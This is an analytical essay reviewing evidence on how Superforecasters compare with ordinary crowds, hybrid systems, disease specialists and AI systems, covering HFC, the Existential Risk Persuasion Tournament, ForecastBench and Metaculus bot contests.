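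The first season gives even less reason to think that the models improved people's judgement. Beger and Ward estimated that seeing a chart helped slightly and that seeing a model's forecast hurt slightly. Volunteers who saw only charts scored 0.25, those who saw neither scored 0.30, and those who saw both scored 0.37. But the charts-only group was also ahead on questions that had no chart, so the charts can't fully explain its lead. Even on the ten questions where the model did best, volunteers who had seen its forecasts did worse than those who hadn't.

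If those volunteers had copied the model, they would have beaten everyone else on those questions. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, note that people often mistrust and underuse models, which would fit this result. The groups were also small, with 20 charts-only volunteers and 40 who saw the model on those ten questions, so a few unusually good or bad forecasters could have produced the whole pattern. Beger and Ward stress that differences between people and between questions were far larger than any effect of the tools.

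### Finding skilled people among strangers

HFC's most relevant result for the Superforecaster question is mainly about its human forecasters. Himmelstein and colleagues asked how soon a team can tell who will forecast well, and whether early success lasts. For each person, they had results from tests taken at sign-up, which covered number puzzles, logical reasoning, open-mindedness and political knowledge, and a record on questions that had already resolved.

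They measured that record in three ways. The simplest averaged each person's accuracy after standardising it within each question, so that nobody gained by choosing easy ones. The second also accounted for how long before the outcome each forecast was made. The third used item response theory, a method from educational testing, and also gave more weight to questions that separated good forecasters from poor ones.

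Test scores were useful only at first. Together with age, gender and education, they accounted for 14% of the differences between forecasters in 2018. Once about 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted future accuracy better. After 80 had resolved, the researchers used past performance, test scores and activity to predict accuracy on the remaining 108 questions. Their models explained 34% of the differences between forecasters with the simplest measure of skill, 41% with the second and 57% with the third. These percentages describe lasting differences between people, so they do not show how well anyone could predict the score of a single forecast.

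In ACE, the year-to-year correlation in accuracy was 0.65, so one year's accuracy accounted for about 42% of the variation in the next year's. The two results aren't strictly comparable, but skill persisted to a roughly similar degree in HFC, among forecasters who had not been selected for it.

Some of that persistence in 2018 reflected effort. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted later accuracy better than the volunteer's estimated skill did. Effort and skill were just as hard to separate in ACE.

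The second season helps to separate the two, because the weekly payment made people's activity much more uniform. This time, estimated skill was the best performance measure as soon as it became available. With 200 questions resolved, the models explained 41% to 53% of the differences between forecasters on the remaining 198. But skill took longer to detect, probably because each person's forecasts were spread over many more questions. After 80 questions, the best measure explained only 35% of the differences, compared with 57% a year earlier.

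The result held for both unpaid enthusiasts and paid workers. ACE's participants were volunteers with an interest in world politics, and forecasting skill might have been stable only among people like them. Only 11% of the 2019 workers had a university degree, and two thirds were overconfident on the political knowledge quiz, yet their past accuracy predicted their future accuracy.

To test whether identifying good forecasters improves the aggregate forecast a buyer would use, Himmelstein and colleagues split the first season's questions by date. They estimated skill on the first 60 questions, used the next 64 to work out how to predict accuracy, and weighted people's forecasts accordingly on the last 64. Every weighting scheme beat the unweighted average, but only modestly (Cohen's d between 0.09 and 0.16). Weighting also helped in the second season, when the final test covered 98 questions.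 The schemes that used past accuracy did not differ significantly from one another that season, so having a reasonable measure of skill mattered much more than having the most sophisticated one.

Another simulation, by Benjamin and colleagues, removed some of the forecasters with the worst records each time a batch of questions closed and took a simple average of the rest. The Brier score fell from 0.397 to 0.376, even though the average used only 61% of the forecasts. Removing a similar share at random raised the score slightly, to 0.402. When the simulation also capped the number of forecasts for popular questions, it reached 0.375 with only 38% of the forecasts.

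This need not conflict with the Metaculus analysis, in which small groups of top users never clearly beat the full crowd. Dropping the worst forecasters is much less selective than keeping only the best 30 or fewer, and it leaves plenty of people to notice new information. A team choosing forecasters from a short record may do better to start by dropping the worst than by picking the best.

HFC reproduced only part of what made Superforecasters successful in ACE. SAGE's members could read and comment on one another's reasoning, but Benjamin and colleagues describe giving the best forecasters more weight rather than grouping them into elite teams, which had itself improved accuracy in ACE. HFC therefore supports the claim that good forecasters can be found outside the original tournament, but it can't show how good its best newcomers would have become after working together for years.

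### The claim that Superforecasters beat hybrid systems

Good Judgment says on its track-record page, as copied in Longterm Wiki, that 100 Superforecasters beat hybrid systems that combined machine learning with forecasts from more than 1,000 people. In that summary, the company gives no scores and does not identify the questions or who ran the comparison.

The size of the crowd suggests that the contest was part of HFC, since SAGE and the control group had 1,085 forecasters between them in 2019. But neither IARPA's summary of the programme nor SAGE's account of its results includes a Superforecaster team. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023), a review of hybrid forecasting that Tetlock co-wrote, was an obvious place to report such a win. It reports that SAGE's approach was more accurate than human forecasters alone, but does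 not compare Superforecasters with a hybrid system. It is therefore not established that IARPA ran or scored the contest, or even that the contest used HFC's questions.

The claim could easily be true. SAGE had about 10% less error than an ordinary crowd, while the Superforecasters' aggregate in Karvetski's white paper had 25% less error than Good Judgment Open's. If that lead carried over to HFC, 100 Superforecasters would have beaten SAGE comfortably. It might not carry over in full, because nearly half of HFC's questions followed a regular data series. On those questions, even a simple model was about as accurate as the average person, and good judgement may have had less to add. Without the questions and the scores, we can't tell how large the win was or whether the two sides forecast under the same conditions.

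## Superforecasters against specialists and AI systems: COVID-19, long-term risks and ForecastBench

HFC had no group of specialists, so it can't show whether a skilled generalist forecasts better than someone who knows the subject. The most useful attempts to find out concern infectious disease, but none included certified Superforecasters as a separate group.

### Disease forecasting

From January 2019 to March 2020, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the forecasting company Hypermind ran a disease-forecasting contest, which ended as COVID-19 was spreading around the world. Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, report that 562 volunteers made forecasts on 61 questions about 19 diseases. Of the volunteers, 54% were public-health professionals and 15% worked in other health-related fields.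 The contest also drew 132 skilled forecasters whom Hypermind had vetted on its prediction market, and only 11 of them reported any health background.

Seven of the ten best forecasters had a health background, about as many as expected given that 69% of participants had one. Five of the ten were Hypermind's skilled forecasters, who made up only 23% of participants. The winner was one of the few people in both groups. These results hint that forecasting skill mattered more than medical knowledge, but Hypermind's forecasters would take five or more of the ten places by chance about 6% of the time. The leaderboard also rewarded people for forecasting early and on many questions, so some of their success may reflect effort.

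How the forecasts were combined mattered much more. On 54 of the questions, the average participant had a Brier score of 0.466, no better than giving every answer the same probability (0.465). A simple average of the forecasts scored 0.331. Hypermind's algorithm scored 0.245 by giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then extremizing the result.

Sell and colleagues don't give separate scores for specialists and skilled forecasters, but an unpublished extension of their study does. According to technicalities and Yagudin, the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%, and this was the only study they could find that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (IFP, 2023), by Yagudin and Gavin Leech, gives more detail, based on a talk from Hypermind. Experts who also had forecasting experience did best. The article's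 217 forecasting problems were the possible answers to only 61 questions, so a 3% difference could easily be luck. But the experts had all volunteered for a forecasting contest and were probably better at forecasting than typical specialists, so the comparison may understate the forecasters' advantage.

People sometimes cite several studies of human COVID-19 forecasts led by Thomas McAndrew, a public-health researcher at Lehigh University, in this debate, but two of the main ones don't compare forecasters with specialists. For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed 41 experts in disease modelling 13 times between February and May 2020. In the first four surveys, the experts' combined forecast of US cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. In the other nine it was off by 2.5% on average, although errors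 in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out. The experts' median forecasts of US deaths by the end of 2020 ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, and the reported total was 336,802.

McAndrew and Reich stress that the experts' 90% ranges for weekly cases included the true number every time. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* is less favourable and reports that two of the 80% ranges from mid-March missed badly. The range for 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500 cases, but the actual number was 139,061. Both accounts can be true if the experts gave a small probability to very large numbers.

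The other study, *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022), combined forecasts from ordinary users of forecasting sites in the first half of 2021. There were 333 users from Good Judgment Open and 71 from Metaculus. The study compared the combined forecasts with an ensemble of up to 48 computer models. For weekly cases, the average error was 33.5% for the humans and 32.8% for the models. For weekly deaths, it was 7% for the humans and 10% for the models. Each comparison rests on six forecasts, and the paper doesn't score the two sites separately.

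Good Judgment also made forecasts about the pandemic, but it doesn't seem to have published a separate score for them. Its 2021 white paper pooled COVID-19 questions with all the others.

More recent work on other diseases leaves the same gap. In *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025), public-health experts forecast the peak of a flu season about as well as a computer model did, but the study included no non-experts for comparison. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, found that Polymarket did not beat standard benchmarks for flu hospitalisations, and that simple statistical methods beat it on measles cases. Having money at stake therefore doesn't guarantee that traders with little knowledge of epidemiology will forecast disease well. It is unknown whether Superforecasters would do better.

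### Arb's review and Good Judgment's reply

In a March 2022 review for Arb, technicalities and Yagudin looked for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts and found surprisingly few. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. In others, the experts were not aiming only at accuracy, or the group was too small for its combined forecast to be reliable. The reviewers were more confident about other comparisons, at 99% that forecasters beat the general public and 95% that forecasters beat simple models.

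The "dilettantes" in Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* were experts with PhDs who were forecasting outside their own area. The book was therefore not about whether generalists match experts, although many people remember it as showing that they do.

Hatch replied in the comments that most of the research that technicalities and Yagudin cited did not include Superforecasters, which made it hard to draw conclusions. Hatch also rejected the idea of a contest, arguing that combining Superforecasters and experts as much as possible gives the best results.

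The objection about missing Superforecasters is correct, but it also undermines the claim that they beat specialists, because it means the existing studies can't show whether Superforecasters are better. The case for combining the two groups is plausible, and Hypermind's finding that experts with forecasting experience did best gives it some support. But that finding was about individuals with both kinds of experience, and a mixed team might work differently.

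A year later, Leech and Yagudin were somewhat more favourable to forecasters in an article for IFP. They suspected that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts without training in probabilistic forecasting, but wrote that there was too little data to say whether top forecasters beat top experts. Yagudin co-leads a group of professional forecasters, so this isn't an entirely neutral judgement.

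### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Arb's reviewers also suspected, with 40% confidence, that expertise might matter more in complex technical fields such as machine learning. A tournament that began a few months later provided some evidence. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters to discuss threats to humanity and forecast on 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025.

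The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and specialists were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

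Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which made the rules hard to beat and the questions a poor way to tell two groups of good forecasters apart. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the difference between the groups.

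Superforecasters did clearly worse on AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The benchmarks are MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
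|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

How much this shows about superforecasters depends on how closely the four outcomes are related. The specialists gave each outcome about two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they amount to a single surprise, they provide little more evidence than one question would, and favour the specialists by perhaps 3 to 1. The correct ratio is probably closer to 3 to 1.

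Superforecasters were too optimistic on both climate questions, but less so than the specialists. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Superforecasters seem to have expected less technological change in general, not just in AI, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate but less accurate on AI.

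Superforecasters may also have adjusted since then. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey published in February 2026 in which superforecasters were the most bullish group about automated forecasting. Their median forecast was that AI would beat the superforecasters' benchmark by 2028.

This evidence doesn't settle whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used superforecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk, which were much lower than those of most specialists. One reason for using them was that the limited evidence on track records favoured superforecasters. The tournament's results weaken that argument, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on risks by 2100.

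### How ForecastBench compares people and machines

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, the only leaderboard that compares AI systems with Superforecasters. Tetlock is one of its creators. Half of its questions are "market questions" from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are "dataset questions", which software generates from data series such as share prices and records of armed conflict.

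The superforecasters and the newer AI systems have not answered the same questions. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, while AI systems get new questions every round. To compare them, the Institute adjusts each score for question difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market's error on the day the forecasts were due.

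The superforecasters' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.083 on the 57 resolved market questions, and the market scored 0.100 (both on the 0 to 1 scale). The superforecasters' adjusted score is therefore −0.017. An AI system that beats the market by the same amount on different questions gets the same adjusted score. Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute estimates their difficulty from how other forecasters did. It then converts the results to a Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

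AI systems have been catching up with superforecasters quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. The Institute projected that AI would reach parity in late 2026. In July 2026, it announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this had probably happened.

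On dataset questions, AI systems matched the superforecasters in May 2026. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only these questions. On market questions, a system from Cassi AI overtook the superforecasters at the end of June. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6 in the latest detailed figures, which Dominus took from the leaderboard on 11 August. The superforecasters were still first overall in early July, with a score of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*.

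"Parity" here means that the Institute found no statistically significant difference. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, so its results are compatible with equal accuracy but also with a modest lead for either side, especially as the human score on market questions is based on only 57 questions. The Institute says that the results fit parity better than a win for AI.

Changes in the published index are also easy to misread. In April, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system scored 75.8. The superforecasters' score then fell by almost five points, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to the conversion formula, which depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions and so lowered the score when harder questions were added.

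### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this dispute because it sells Superforecasters' forecasts, and it is also building its own AI forecasting tools. Some of its objections are still sound.

The most obvious weakness of the comparison is that the human forecasts are two years old and concern different questions. The Institute acknowledges that this makes the comparison less reliable over time. But in its simulations, difficulty-adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. Dominus also checked whether the mix of market questions in 2024 had favoured either side, and correcting for it barely changed the superforecasters' adjusted score.

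The working conditions are a more serious problem. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that Superforecasters had to answer many questions under time pressure and did not work in teams. About eight people forecast on each question, whereas a basic commercial project has at least 16, who can also update their forecasts. Teams and frequent updates contributed to the Superforecasters' success in ACE, so the 2024 score probably understates what they can do.

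A commenter on an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare a single AI model with the median of a crowd. That complaint matters less now because Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. Forecasters see a market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. But copying alone can't explain Cassi's score. Dominus calculates that submitting the ten-day-old price shown to forecasters would earn 70.9, and submitting the price on the day forecasts were due would earn 72.3. Of 527 entries, only Cassi's and the superforecasters' came close to showing an ability to beat the price provided.

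The superforecasters saw market prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. But if Cassi's system looked up current prices while the superforecasters relied on the old ones, that difference could account for its whole lead of 1.0 points, since fresher prices improve a score by about 1.3 points.

The company's remaining objection is that the questions don't resemble its clients' problems. They are all yes-or-no, and even some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, need little geopolitical judgement. Good Judgment prefers a test by the *Financial Times* on Federal Reserve decisions, which it summarises in its July reply. In that test an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, whereas Superforecasters have. The system's own explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. The test covered only one system, and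 it used past decisions of a kind that Superforecasters have an unusually good record of forecasting.

### Tests on the same questions

Hatch has invited the leading AI companies to a direct contest, so far without success. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

Commentators disagree about what to conclude in the meantime. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses published in August, concluded that no bot had been shown to equal a superforecaster and called for more live tournaments. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considered it settled that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. Alexander thought the remaining task was to learn how well AI handles other kinds of questions, such as what would happen if a particular party won an election.

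The best live evidence comes from Metaculus, where Pro Forecasters answer the same questions as bots, although the Pros are not certified Superforecasters. In its July reply, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead in these contests, but that lead had already almost disappeared in the spring 2026 round. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer, compared with 1.25 points in the spring and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The summer difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), although four of the ten Pros still ranked above every individual bot.
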